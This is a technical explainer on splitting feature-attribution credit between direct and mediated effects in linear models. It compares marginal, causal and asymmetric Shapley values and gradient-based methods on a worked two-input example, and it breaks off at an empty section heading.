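# Splitting credit between direct and mediated effects in linear models with correlated inputs

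## How a linear prediction comes to have direct and mediated parts

A linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each input by a fixed number, the input's coefficient, and adding up the products. Feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input a number for its contribution. When the inputs are unrelated, there is little dispute that an input contributes its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Disputes begin when one input influences another. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature, with a coefficient of zero for season. Winter still lowers the prediction, because it lowers the temperature. An attribution method has to assign that reduction to season, to temperature, or partly to each.

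In symbols, a model $f$ takes inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and an attribution method gives each input a credit $\phi_i$ such that

$$f(x)=f_0+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_n.$$

The baseline $f_0$ is the reference prediction from which we measure contributions. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) allows the baseline to vary with the purpose of the attribution. Heskes and colleagues use the common choice, the average prediction over the data. Additivity, which many papers call efficiency, requires the credits to sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline. This requirement creates the difficulty when an effect passes through two inputs on its way to the prediction.

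### Direct, mediated and total effects

These terms come from sociology. In *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis*, Alwin and Hauser (1975) define the total effect of one variable on another as the change that a given shift in the first induces in the second, by whatever mechanism. The mediated (or indirect) effect is the part that passes through intervening variables, called mediators. The direct effect is the part that remains when those mediators stay constant. Alwin and Hauser add that "direct" is always relative to a model, since someone may later find another mediator within what looked like a direct link. This concern is smaller when the affected variable is a linear model's prediction, because the model's formula shows how each input enters it.

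The direct and mediated parts can have opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill's direct effect may be harmful, but its mediated effect is protective because it prevents pregnancy, which also promotes thrombosis. Which effect matters depends on the question. In a hiring discrimination case, Pearl notes, the court wants to know whether sex or race influenced the decision directly, apart from any effect through the applicant's qualifications. Someone deciding whether to give a drug to a whole population needs the total effect, including side effects.

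The mediated part can also be the larger one. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) estimates from American mortgage records that race has a direct effect on loan denial of 1.9 percentage points and a mediated effect of 6.1 points, with debt-to-income ratio and credit score among the mediators. SHAP, the most popular family of attribution software, gave race only 0.8 points when applied to a classifier trained on the same records. The paper attributes the difference to SHAP moving the mediated effect into the mediators' credits. That would explain why the 6.1 points are missing from race's credit, but it doesn't obviously explain why the credit is 0.8 points rather than 1.9. Part of that gap may arise because the credit is measured against an average, while the effect is measured between groups.

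### Multiplying along paths

A small example is enough to show the problem in numbers. Suppose a model has two inputs. $X_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and it influences $X_2$:

$$X_2=0.5\,X_1+\text{noise}.$$

The noise is independent of $X_1$, with mean 0 and variance 0.75, so $X_2$ also has mean 0 and variance 1. The number 0.5 is the link slope, written $\alpha$: the expected change in $X_2$ per unit change in $X_1$. The model is

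$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_2,$$

and its average prediction, the baseline, is 0. In the case to be explained, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, so the prediction is $2+6=8$. An additive method has 8 units to hand out.

In 1918, the American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a method for tracing effects through such systems, which he restated in *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934). In his diagrams, an arrow runs from each cause to each variable it directly affects, and every arrow has a coefficient. According to Wright's *Statistical Methods in Biology*, a path contributes the product of its coefficients, and the contributions of all the paths connecting two variables add up to their correlation. The total effect is the sum over only the paths that follow the arrows forward, from cause to effect.

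Two forward paths lead from $X_1$ to the prediction. The direct path has coefficient 1, so at $x_1=2$ it contributes $1\times2=2$. The path through $X_2$ has coefficients 0.5 and 2, whose product is 1, so it contributes another 2. The total effect of $X_1$ is therefore 4. Only one forward path leads from $X_2$ to the prediction. Its coefficient is 2, so at $x_2=3$ it contributes 6. $X_2$ has no mediated effect because changing $X_2$ does not change $X_1$.

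More mediators only add more products to the sum. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give an example with two mediators, where $X_2=2X_1$, $X_3=3X_1$ and $Y=5X_1+X_2+X_3$. When $X_1$ moves from 0 to 1, $Y$ rises by 10, of which 5 comes directly from $X_1$, 2 through $X_2$ and 3 through $X_3$. They also observe that most of the competing definitions of direct and indirect effects give these same path values in linear systems, though not necessarily in nonlinear ones. So people can agree on how much each path contributes in a linear model and still disagree about which input deserves the credit.

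Alwin and Hauser get the same quantities without tracing paths, by fitting a sequence of regressions that adds the variables in causal order. Regressing the prediction on $X_1$ alone gives a slope of 2, the total effect per unit. Adding $X_2$ lowers the slope on $X_1$ to 1, the direct effect per unit. The difference of 1 is the mediated effect per unit. Multiplying by $x_1=2$ again gives a total effect of 4, a direct effect of 2 and a mediated effect of 2.

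Wright measured every variable in standard deviations. The prediction in the example has variance 7, so the path coefficients become 0.378 from $X_1$ to the prediction, 0.756 from $X_2$ to the prediction, and still 0.5 between the inputs. The direct path from $X_1$ contributes 0.378 and the mediated path contributes $0.5\times0.756=0.378$, so the effect is still half direct and half mediated. Alwin and Hauser prove that rescaling does not change these proportions.

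In the standardized example, the correlation between $X_2$ and the prediction is 0.945, which is 0.189 more than the path coefficient of 0.756. Early path analysts mistakenly defined the indirect effect as this difference. Finney (1972), in *Indirect Effects in Path Analysis*, pointed out that the difference can also contain association due to a shared prior cause, or to correlation among variables whose causes the model leaves unexplained. Here, none of the 0.189 is an effect of $X_2$, because all of it comes from $X_1$ moving both $X_2$ and the prediction.

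All these effects are on the model's prediction, not on the outcome in the world. Wright illustrated the difference by predicting children's intelligence test scores from their parents' scores and a grade for the home environment. The coefficient for environment was +0.35 among adopted children and −0.13 among children living with their own parents. Wright concluded that the regressions were good prediction equations but that neither coefficient had a biological meaning. In the running example, the coefficients 1 and 2 are facts about the model and can be read directly from it, but the link slope of 0.5 is a claim about how the inputs behave in the world. The mediated effect depends on that slope, so it is accurate only to the extent that the claim is.

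### The same two units, counted twice

If each input were credited with its total effect, $X_1$ would get 4 and $X_2$ would get 6. These credits sum to 10, but the prediction is only 8 above the baseline.

To see where the extra 2 comes from, split the value of $X_2$. Given $x_1=2$, one would expect $X_2$ to be 1. It is actually 3, so 1 unit of it came from $X_1$ and 2 units came from the noise. After multiplying by the coefficient 2, the prediction has three pieces:

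$$8=\underbrace{2}_{X_1\text{ directly}}+\underbrace{2}_{X_1\text{ through }X_2}+\underbrace{4}_{X_2\text{'s own variation}}.$$

The middle piece is part of the total effect of $X_1$, because $X_1$ produced it, and part of the effect of $X_2$, because it reaches the prediction through the coefficient on $X_2$. Adding the two total effects therefore counts it twice. With coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in place of 1 and 2, their sum exceeds the prediction by $\alpha\beta_2x_1$, whatever the value of $x_2$.

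*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) warns against this double counting in methods that try to credit indirect causes, and says that avoiding it requires a complete causal graph, which most applications lack. In the running example, the graph is complete and every number is known, but the total effects still sum to 10. A method that reports one number per input and respects additivity therefore also needs a rule for where to subtract 2 units.

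### The Shapley value

Most of the literature starts from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the inputs are the players. The method starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Since that change can depend on which inputs were revealed earlier, the method averages it over every possible order.

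To carry this out one needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule for what the model is expected to predict when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known or set. With $n$ inputs, and $N$ for the set of all of them, the credit of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change when $i$ joins the inputs in $S$, and the fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The number of sets doubles with every added input, so exact computation soon becomes slow.

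Shapley values are the only credits that satisfy four axioms, which Singal and Michailidis and Heskes and colleagues both list:

- Efficiency: the credits sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, which here is the prediction minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get equal credit.
- Linearity: if one combines two value functions with fixed weights, the credits combine with the same weights.
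- Null player: an input that never changes the value of any set gets zero.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* uses "additivity" for the linearity axiom, while most explanation papers use it to mean efficiency. Singal and Michailidis illustrate symmetry with a borrowed example in which a hundred fishermen overfish a lake and the fish die out, as they would have even if only ten had overfished. No single fisherman made a difference, but the Shapley value gives each of them a hundredth of the responsibility.

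With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

Adding the two lines cancels $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ and leaves $v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing)$, which is 8 in the running example under any value function. Subtracting them gives $\phi_1-\phi_2=v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$. So the sum of the credits is fixed, and only the difference between them depends on what one expects the model to predict when only one input is known. The axioms single out one way of averaging once $v$ is chosen, but they don't determine which $v$ to choose.

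Take one possible choice. When someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$, let $X_2$ respond as it would in the world, so that its expected value becomes $\alpha x_1$. When someone sets $X_2$, let $X_1$ stay at its average of 0, since $X_2$ does not cause it. Then $v(\{1\})=(\beta_1+\alpha\beta_2)x_1$ and $v(\{2\})=\beta_2x_2$, and the formula gives

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac12\alpha\beta_2x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2-\tfrac12\alpha\beta_2x_1.$$

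If $X_1$ comes first, the expected prediction rises from 0 to 4 and then to 8, so each input gets a credit of 4. If $X_2$ comes first, the expected prediction rises from 0 to 6 and then to 8, so $X_2$ gets 6 and $X_1$ gets 2. Averaged over the two orders, the credits are 3 for $X_1$ and 5 for $X_2$.

### Full, partial and no credit

Heskes and colleagues compared several kinds of Shapley value on four causal structures, using a linear model with two inputs. Only three patterns of credit came out. They differ in how much of the mediated effect goes to the upstream input, and in the running example they look like this:

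| Credit to $X_1$ for the mediated effect | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Partial (half) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Full | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If $X_1$ gets no credit for the mediated effect, it gets only its direct effect, and $X_2$ gets everything that passes through its coefficient. Full credit gives $X_1$ its total effect and $X_2$ only the 4 units that came from its own variation. For a chain like this one, marginal Shapley values, which ignore the dependence between inputs, give $X_1$ no credit; causal Shapley values, which use the value function just worked through, give it half; and asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders with causes before effects, give it full credit.

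*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers a pure chain, in which a signal reaches the outcome only through a mediator, and asks which of the two should count as more responsible. It calls the answer a convention rather than a law, and requires only that a method give the two different numbers. By that standard the full-credit row looks like a failure, with 4 and 4. But the tie is an accident of the values chosen, and with $x_2=4$ the same rule would give 4 and 6. (The running example also has a direct path from $X_1$, which the pure chain lacks.)

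Reading any of the three values of $\phi_1$ as the change in the prediction per unit of $X_1$ would be a mistake, one that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found in published applied work. A one-unit increase in $X_1$ raises the prediction by 1 if $X_2$ is held fixed and by 2 on average if $X_2$ responds. The second figure equals the no-credit value only by coincidence, since that value is the direct effect of a two-unit move. The full move from 0 to 2 raises the prediction by 2 if $X_2$ is held fixed, which matches the no-credit value, and by 4 on average if $X_2$ responds, which matches the full-credit value. The 3 in the middle row is an average of these two changes and is not the expected effect of the move in either case.

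## Deciding which correlations count as causal paths

The mediated effect in the running example depends on an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, but the data show only that the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. Several causal arrangements produce that correlation, and in some of them $X_1$ has no mediated effect. Anyone who wants to credit mediated effects must first decide which arrangement holds, mostly using knowledge from outside the data.

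### Four structures behind one correlation

Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that give two inputs the same joint distribution, and illustrate each with an everyday example. All four fit the running example if the inputs are jointly normal. Joint normality also makes every conditional average linear.

- In a chain, $X_1$ causes $X_2$. Season influences temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals. The running example has had this structure so far, with $X_2=0.5X_1+\text{noise}$.
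- In a fork, $X_2$ causes $X_1$. Now $X_2$ is season, $X_1$ is temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy. The equation becomes $X_1=0.5X_2+\text{noise}$.
- With a hidden common cause, neither input affects the other, but a variable $Z$ outside the model affects both. $X_1$ is obesity, $X_2$ is sleep apnea, the model predicts hours of sleep, and $Z$ might be a genetic predisposition. If $Z$ has variance 1 and enters each input with coefficient 0.707, the correlation is again 0.5.
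- With mutual influence, obesity worsens sleep apnea and sleep apnea worsens obesity.

Normally distributed data on $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone can't distinguish these four cases. For season and temperature, the direction is still obvious, since a warm day in January doesn't change the season. Obesity and sleep apnea are harder. Heskes and colleagues describe mutual influence as the more common assumption there, but a shared genetic cause would produce the same correlation.

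### Setting a value versus observing it

The structures differ in what happens when someone changes an input, which Pearl's do-operator expresses. The conditional average $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=2]$ is taken over the cases that happen to have $X_1=2$, while $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid do(X_1=2)]$ is the average of $X_2$ after someone has forced $X_1$ to 2 in every case. In a causal diagram, forcing a variable deletes all arrows into it and leaves the arrows out of it in place.

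The table applies this to $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$. The last two columns insert the averages into the model $f=x_1+2x_2$.

| Structure | Average $X_2$ after $do(X_1=2)$ | Average $X_1$ after $do(X_2=3)$ | Expected prediction after $do(X_1=2)$ | Expected prediction after $do(X_2=3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Fork | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Mutual influence | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7.5 |

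Observing the values instead of setting them gives 1, 1.5, 4 and 7.5 in every row. In the chain, setting $X_1$ shifts the expected value of $X_2$ as much as observing $X_1$ does, because the two are correlated only through the effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$. Setting $X_2$ leaves $X_1$ at its average, just as heating a city does not change the season. With a hidden common cause, treating obesity does not change the genes, so sleep apnea also stays at its average. A Shapley value for two inputs depends on the structure only through the last two columns, so the four rows split the same 8 units in four different ways.

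Confusing observing a variable with setting it can matter even in a small system. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* works through a chain from $X$ to $M$ to $Y$ and explains $M$ using the other two variables. Setting $Y$ to 1 gives an expected value of 0.75, while observing $Y=1$ gives 0.889 because a high $Y$ is evidence that $X$ was also high.

The numbers in the mutual-influence row depend on how the inputs influence each other. Heskes and colleagues treat the observed distribution as the equilibrium of a process in which the inputs keep adjusting to each other. Under that assumption, if someone holds $X_1$ at 2, $X_2$ settles around 1, as it does among cases observed with $X_1=2$. But two simultaneous equations, $X_1=0.268X_2+\text{noise}$ and $X_2=0.268X_1+\text{noise}$, with independent noises of equal variance, also give a correlation of 0.5,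 and under these, setting $X_1$ to 2 moves $X_2$ to only 0.54.

### Which thing does an intervention change?

So far, setting $X_1$ has meant changing something in the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, mean something else. They separate each real feature, such as the temperature outdoors, from the number that someone enters into the model. Normally the two are equal. But an analyst can enter a different number in one slot, and no other slot will respond. If $S$ is the set of inputs that the analyst sets and $\bar S$ contains the rest, then

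$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=P(X_{\bar S}).$$

The inputs in $\bar S$ keep their usual joint distribution and lose only their dependence on the inputs in $S$. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a program's inputs cause its output. In the running example, setting the program's first input to 2 and averaging over the second gives an expected prediction of 2 under all four structures.

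Heskes and colleagues also define credit by intervention, but they do not separate the model's inputs from the real features. They object that this separation limits credit to direct effects, so a genetic marker that acts entirely through other inputs would get none. They also compare two days at 13 degrees, a temperature that is low for the autumn day and high for the winter day. If the model makes little direct use of season, an explanation that separates inputs from features treats both days alike.

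Both sides' derivations are correct, but they get different answers because they draw different diagrams. An analyst can carry out Janzing and colleagues' intervention by changing the model's inputs directly, and can check the result without knowing anything about the world. Nobody can set the season, so the other answer has to come from an assumed diagram and an estimated link slope. But Janzing and colleagues' answer is wrong for someone who wants to know how predictions would change if people's circumstances changed. When a loan applicant pays off a debt, for example, her credit score will probably change too, and the model will receive both new numbers.

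Heskes and colleagues prove that the two answers coincide when all dependence between the inputs comes from hidden common causes, and that setting inputs gives the same result as observing them when all dependence comes from mutual influence. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, reaches a related result for two inputs. He computes credits with the arrow pointing from $X_1$ to $X_2$, computes them again with the arrow reversed, and averages the two. The average is exactly the conditional Shapley value, which fills in missing inputs from their distribution given the observed ones. He concludes that conditioning treats every correlation as causation in both directions, and recommends marginal Shapley values instead. This is a good argument against conditioning by default, but it is weaker where mutual influence is a reasonable belief, as it may be for sleep apnea.

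Janzing later also worked with real-world causal diagrams but didn't adopt causal Shapley values. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), which he wrote with Minorics, Blöbaum and three others, is about what a variable adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. The paper describes a chain in which only the first variable should receive credit by that standard, while causal Shapley values also credit the second. People who agree that real-world causes matter can therefore still disagree about which quantity to attribute.

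### Two meanings of "interventional"

This dispute made the word "interventional" confusing. Janzing and colleagues' usage took hold first, and many authors call a Shapley value "interventional" if it ignores causal links between inputs. Rozenfeld treats "marginal" and "interventional" as synonyms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also uses "interventional" for the marginal kind, and notes the implicit assumption that one can intervene on the features independently. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly says that an input has no interventional effect if the model's formula does not use it, even if it influences other inputs.

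Other papers use "interventional" in nearly the opposite sense. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses it for real-world interventions, whose effects travel from one input to another. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) use it for any value function built on the do-operator, and the marginal value function is the special case that results from separate slots. Heskes and colleagues chose the name "causal" because "interventional" was already in use for the marginal version. To tell which meaning a paper intends, a reader can check which distribution it uses for the inputs that have not been set. If that distribution is $P(X_{\bar S})$ whatever the causal diagram, the method ignores links between inputs.

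### The model's output and the real outcome

It can also be unclear whether an attribution explains the model's output or the real-world outcome. Janzing and colleagues say in a footnote that their $Y$ is the output of the system, not a property of the external world. Heskes and colleagues also average the model's output $f$, but over the real-world consequences of setting an input. At one point they describe their credits as estimating a feature's total effect "on the target", and Taufiq and colleagues read Heskes and colleagues as trying to explain the true outcome. Only $f$ appears in the formula, which supports the reading that the credits explain the model's output.

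By contrast, do-Shapley values target the real outcome. The choice of target changes the answer when some inputs are effects of the outcome. Suppose that $X_2$ in the running example is a symptom and the model predicts the severity of a disease. Forcing the symptom from 0 to 3 raises the prediction by 6, since the model's coefficient is 2, but doesn't change the severity of the disease. Crediting $X_2$ with the 6 units therefore explains the prediction correctly but gives no guidance on treatment.

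Conversely, an input can directly affect the real outcome but not the model's prediction. For example, a rental model may have a coefficient of zero for season even though season directly affects whether customers rent, perhaps because of holidays.

### Working from a partial causal order

With more than a few inputs, hardly anyone can draw the whole diagram. When someone can, and there are no hidden common causes, the calculation is simple. Let $pa(j)$ be the direct causes (the "parents") of input $j$. Then

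$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=\prod_{j\in\bar S}P\bigl(X_j\mid X_{pa(j)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(j)\cap S}\bigr).$$

Each input that nobody has set follows its usual distribution given its parents, and any parent that someone has set takes its set value.

Heskes and colleagues relax this with causal chain graphs. The user sorts the inputs into groups and puts the groups in causal order. Within a group the inputs are on an equal footing, with no order among them. The user then flags each group according to whether its internal dependence comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. If $\mathcal{T}_c$ contains the groups with a hidden common cause and $\mathcal{T}_m$ those with mutual influence, the formula becomes

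$$\begin{aligned}P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))={}&\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_c}P\bigl(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(\tau)\cap S}\bigr)\\&\times\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_m}P\bigl(X_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid X_{pa(\tau)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(\tau)\cap S},\,x_{\tau\cap S}\bigr).\end{aligned}$$

The two products differ only in the final term, $x_{\tau\cap S}$, which stands for the inputs set within the same group. These values affect the rest of the group under mutual influence but not under a hidden common cause. In both cases, the group also responds to values set in earlier groups but not later ones.

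With two inputs, this scheme reproduces the four structures. Putting $X_1$ in a group before $X_2$ gives the chain, and reversing the order gives the fork. Putting both in one group gives the hidden common cause or mutual influence, depending on the flag.

For the bicycle data, Heskes and colleagues put the time trend first, then two coordinates that encode the time of year, then four weather variables (temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity). They treated the seasonal coordinates as sharing a hidden common cause, but not the weather variables. *CAGE* (2024) also uses three groups in its chain graph for an Alzheimer's data set, with common causes in the first and third and interaction in the second.

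The software package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) takes the order and the flags as settings. If the user gives no order, the package treats all inputs as one group, and the flag alone determines whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional. In the running example, changing the flag would change the expected prediction from 2 to 4 after setting $X_1$, so leaving the flag at its default is still a causal assumption.

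Some beliefs don't fit this format because each flag covers a whole group. A user can't say that temperature and humidity influence each other while some third variable drives wind speed and humidity. Heskes and colleagues admit that they did not know how to represent the relations among the weather variables, but they had to set the flag and chose mutual influence. The seasonal pair has a different problem. On 1 January the first coordinate is −1 and the second must be about 0, but the hidden-common-cause flag lets the second vary independently of the first, which produces dates that don't exist. It would be safer to treat the pair as one input, and Jullum and colleagues support assigning credit to groups of inputs.

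Heskes and colleagues' pseudocode also differs slightly from their formula. In a group of inputs with a hidden common cause, the formula preserves the dependence among the unset inputs, whereas the pseudocode draws each one independently. This makes no difference for a linear model with linear links, because the expected prediction depends only on the inputs' averages. It could matter for a model that multiplies inputs together.

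### Estimating the link slopes

Once the user has chosen an arrow, its slope comes from a regression on the inputs alone. For a single cause, the regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the cause:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X_1,X_2)}{\operatorname{var}(X_1)}=\frac{0.5}{1}=0.5.$$

If $X_2$ has several direct causes among the inputs, the slopes come from regressing it on all of them together. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models* (2012) gives each slope as the covariance of $X_2$ with that cause divided by the cause's variance, both conditional on the other causes. Heskes and colleagues do the equivalent for all inputs at once by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the training data.

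The regression gives 0.5 whether or not the arrow is real. If a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation, the true link slope is 0. More often, perhaps, a hidden cause produces part of it. Suppose that $Z$, with variance 1, enters $X_1$ with coefficient $a$ and enters $X_2$ with coefficient $b$, alongside a real link of slope $\alpha$. Since $X_1$ has variance 1, the regression slope is

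$$\hat\alpha=\alpha+ab.$$

With $a=0.5$, $b=0.4$ and a true slope of 0.3, the regression still estimates a slope of 0.5. Setting $X_1$ to 2 would raise $X_2$ to 0.6 rather than 1, so the mediated effect on the prediction would be 1.2 units instead of 2. The direct effect would still be 2.

Adding observed variables to the regression does not always help. *Orthogonal Structure Search for Efficient Causal Discovery from Observational Data* (2019) gives an example in which $X_0$ affects $Y$ only through $X_2$, while a hidden variable affects both $X_2$ and $Y$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_0$ and $X_2$ gives $X_0$ a nonzero slope, although its direct effect is zero. Among cases with the same $X_2$, $X_0$ is correlated with the hidden variable, so its slope includes part of the hidden variable's effect on $Y$. In a chain of three inputs, the same bias could make the first appear to affect the third directly.

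Hidden variables don't necessarily bias every slope. According to *Higher-order least squares* (2021), ordinary regression still recovers the causal slope for observed variables outside the Markov boundary of every hidden variable. In a causal diagram, a variable's Markov boundary consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) finds that the bias also becomes small when there are very many inputs and the hidden variables affect a large share of them, but this helps little with two inputs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) estimates effects despite hidden common causes, provided that the effects are identifiable, meaning that the diagram and the observed distribution together determine them. The effects in the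 two-input example with an unknown $Z$ are not identifiable.

The remaining question is how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) develops this analysis for regression slopes and uses a few extra regressions on observed variables to judge what strength is plausible. In the running example, the mediated effect is $4(0.5-ab)$. It falls to zero when $ab=0.5$, for instance if $Z$ has a coefficient of 0.707 on each input and so accounts for half the variance of each. If the strongest measured cause has coefficients of 0.3 on both inputs, a hidden cause with the same coefficients would lower the mediated effect from 2 units to 1.64.

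## Crediting direct effects only

The simplest way to split the 8 units is to give each input only what passes through its own coefficient. The marginal Shapley value does this. When only the inputs in $S$ are known, it fills in the others from their overall distribution. For a linear model with intercept $\beta_0$, coefficients $\beta_j$ and input averages $\mu_j$, the value function is then

$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\mu_j.$$

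When input $i$ joins $S$, the term $\beta_i\mu_i$ becomes $\beta_ix_i$ and nothing else moves. The change is the same for every $S$, so averaging over the orders leaves it as it is:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

In the running example the credits are $1\times(2-0)=2$ and $2\times(3-0)=6$. They would be the same if the correlation between the inputs were 0.9 or −0.5, or if the arrow pointed the other way.

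Dependence between the inputs does not affect the credit. The method ignores dependence between known and missing inputs by definition. Dependence among the missing inputs has no effect because the model is linear, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages even when the inputs are correlated. Dependence among the missing inputs would matter if the model multiplied the two inputs together. The baseline would then be the average of $X_1X_2$, which is 0.5 here and would be 0 if the inputs were uncorrelated.

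*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) derives the same formula from conditional averages, assuming that the inputs are independent. That derivation fails when inputs are correlated, but the formula still gives the marginal Shapley value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that the formula needs only one multiplication per input. It adds that, for a linear model, averaging over the whole data set gives the same credits as using a single baseline with every input at its average value.

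Changing the baseline case can change the credits. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every input. A man's gender gets a credit of 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1, although the model's prediction for him is the same. With the average as the baseline, the coding does not affect the credit.

### Why the gradient methods agree

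Several methods designed for neural networks also give 2 and 6. Gradient times input multiplies the slope of the output with respect to an input by that input's value. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline case $x'$ to the case at hand and multiplies by the distance travelled:

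$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which works backwards through a network and divides the output's difference from a reference output among the inputs. For a linear step, each input's credit is its weight times its difference from its reference value.

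The slopes in the running example are 1 and 2 everywhere, so averaging them along a line changes nothing, and all three methods reduce to the coefficient times the distance from the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) puts these methods in a common notation with two others. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each unit's output among its inputs in proportion to their weighted values, and occlusion sets one input at a time to zero and records the drop in the output. Both also give 2 and 6 here.

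Gradient times input agrees only because the inputs in the example have an average of 0. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the method implicitly uses zero as its reference. Suppose we add 10 to $X_2$, making its value 13, and rewrite the model as $x_1+2x_2-20$. The predictions are unchanged, but gradient times input now credits $X_2$ with 26. Subtracting the baseline from each input first brings the credit back to 6.

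This agreement shouldn't be counted as several independent confirmations, because the methods' shared requirements force it. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman that characterises all the methods satisfying a short list of axioms, but a shorter argument is enough for a linear model. The model splits into two pieces, $x_1$ and $2x_2$. By linearity, the credits for the whole model are the sums of the credits for the pieces. If an input gets no credit from a piece that doesn't use it, $X_2$ gets nothing from the first piece and $X_1$ gets nothing from the second. Additivity then gives $X_1$ all 2 units of the first piece and $X_2$ all 6 of the second. Any method that meets these three requirements with the same baseline must therefore return 2 and 6. The requirements don't take into account how the inputs affect each other in the world, so the agreement has no bearing on which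 input should get credit for the mediated effect.

The methods can give different results on other models. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of zero for both inputs and a case where they are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit for the output of 1, while the Shapley value with the same baseline gives each input half.

### Zero credit for unused inputs

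The second requirement in that argument is the main axiom in favour of this convention. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call an input a dummy if changing it never changes the output of the model $f$, whatever the other inputs are, and require that a dummy get zero credit. This strong dummy axiom differs from the null-player axiom, which concerns inputs that never change the value function $v$. The two axioms can apply to different inputs when $v$ also depends on how the data are distributed.

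Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with a model that squares one input, $y$, and does not use another, $x$. In nearly all of their data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The prediction for that case is 25, about 22.5 above average. Either value alone identifies the case, so the conditional Shapley value gives each input half, about 11.25, even though $x$ has no effect on the prediction. The marginal Shapley value gives $x$ zero. The same problem appeared when they fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model did not use 7 of the 10 inputs, but the conditional method gave credit to those 7 as well. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such credits that a model uses an input it was supposed to leave out.

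*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker version of the axiom, which requires zero credit only if neither the model nor the density of the data depends on the input. The paper remarks that value functions that use the data density will easily fail Sundararajan and Najmi's version. That seems right, and it limits what the stronger version can prove. The two sides disagree mostly about whether credit should describe the model's formula, and anyone who accepts the stronger version has already decided that it should.

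### Changing one slot at a time

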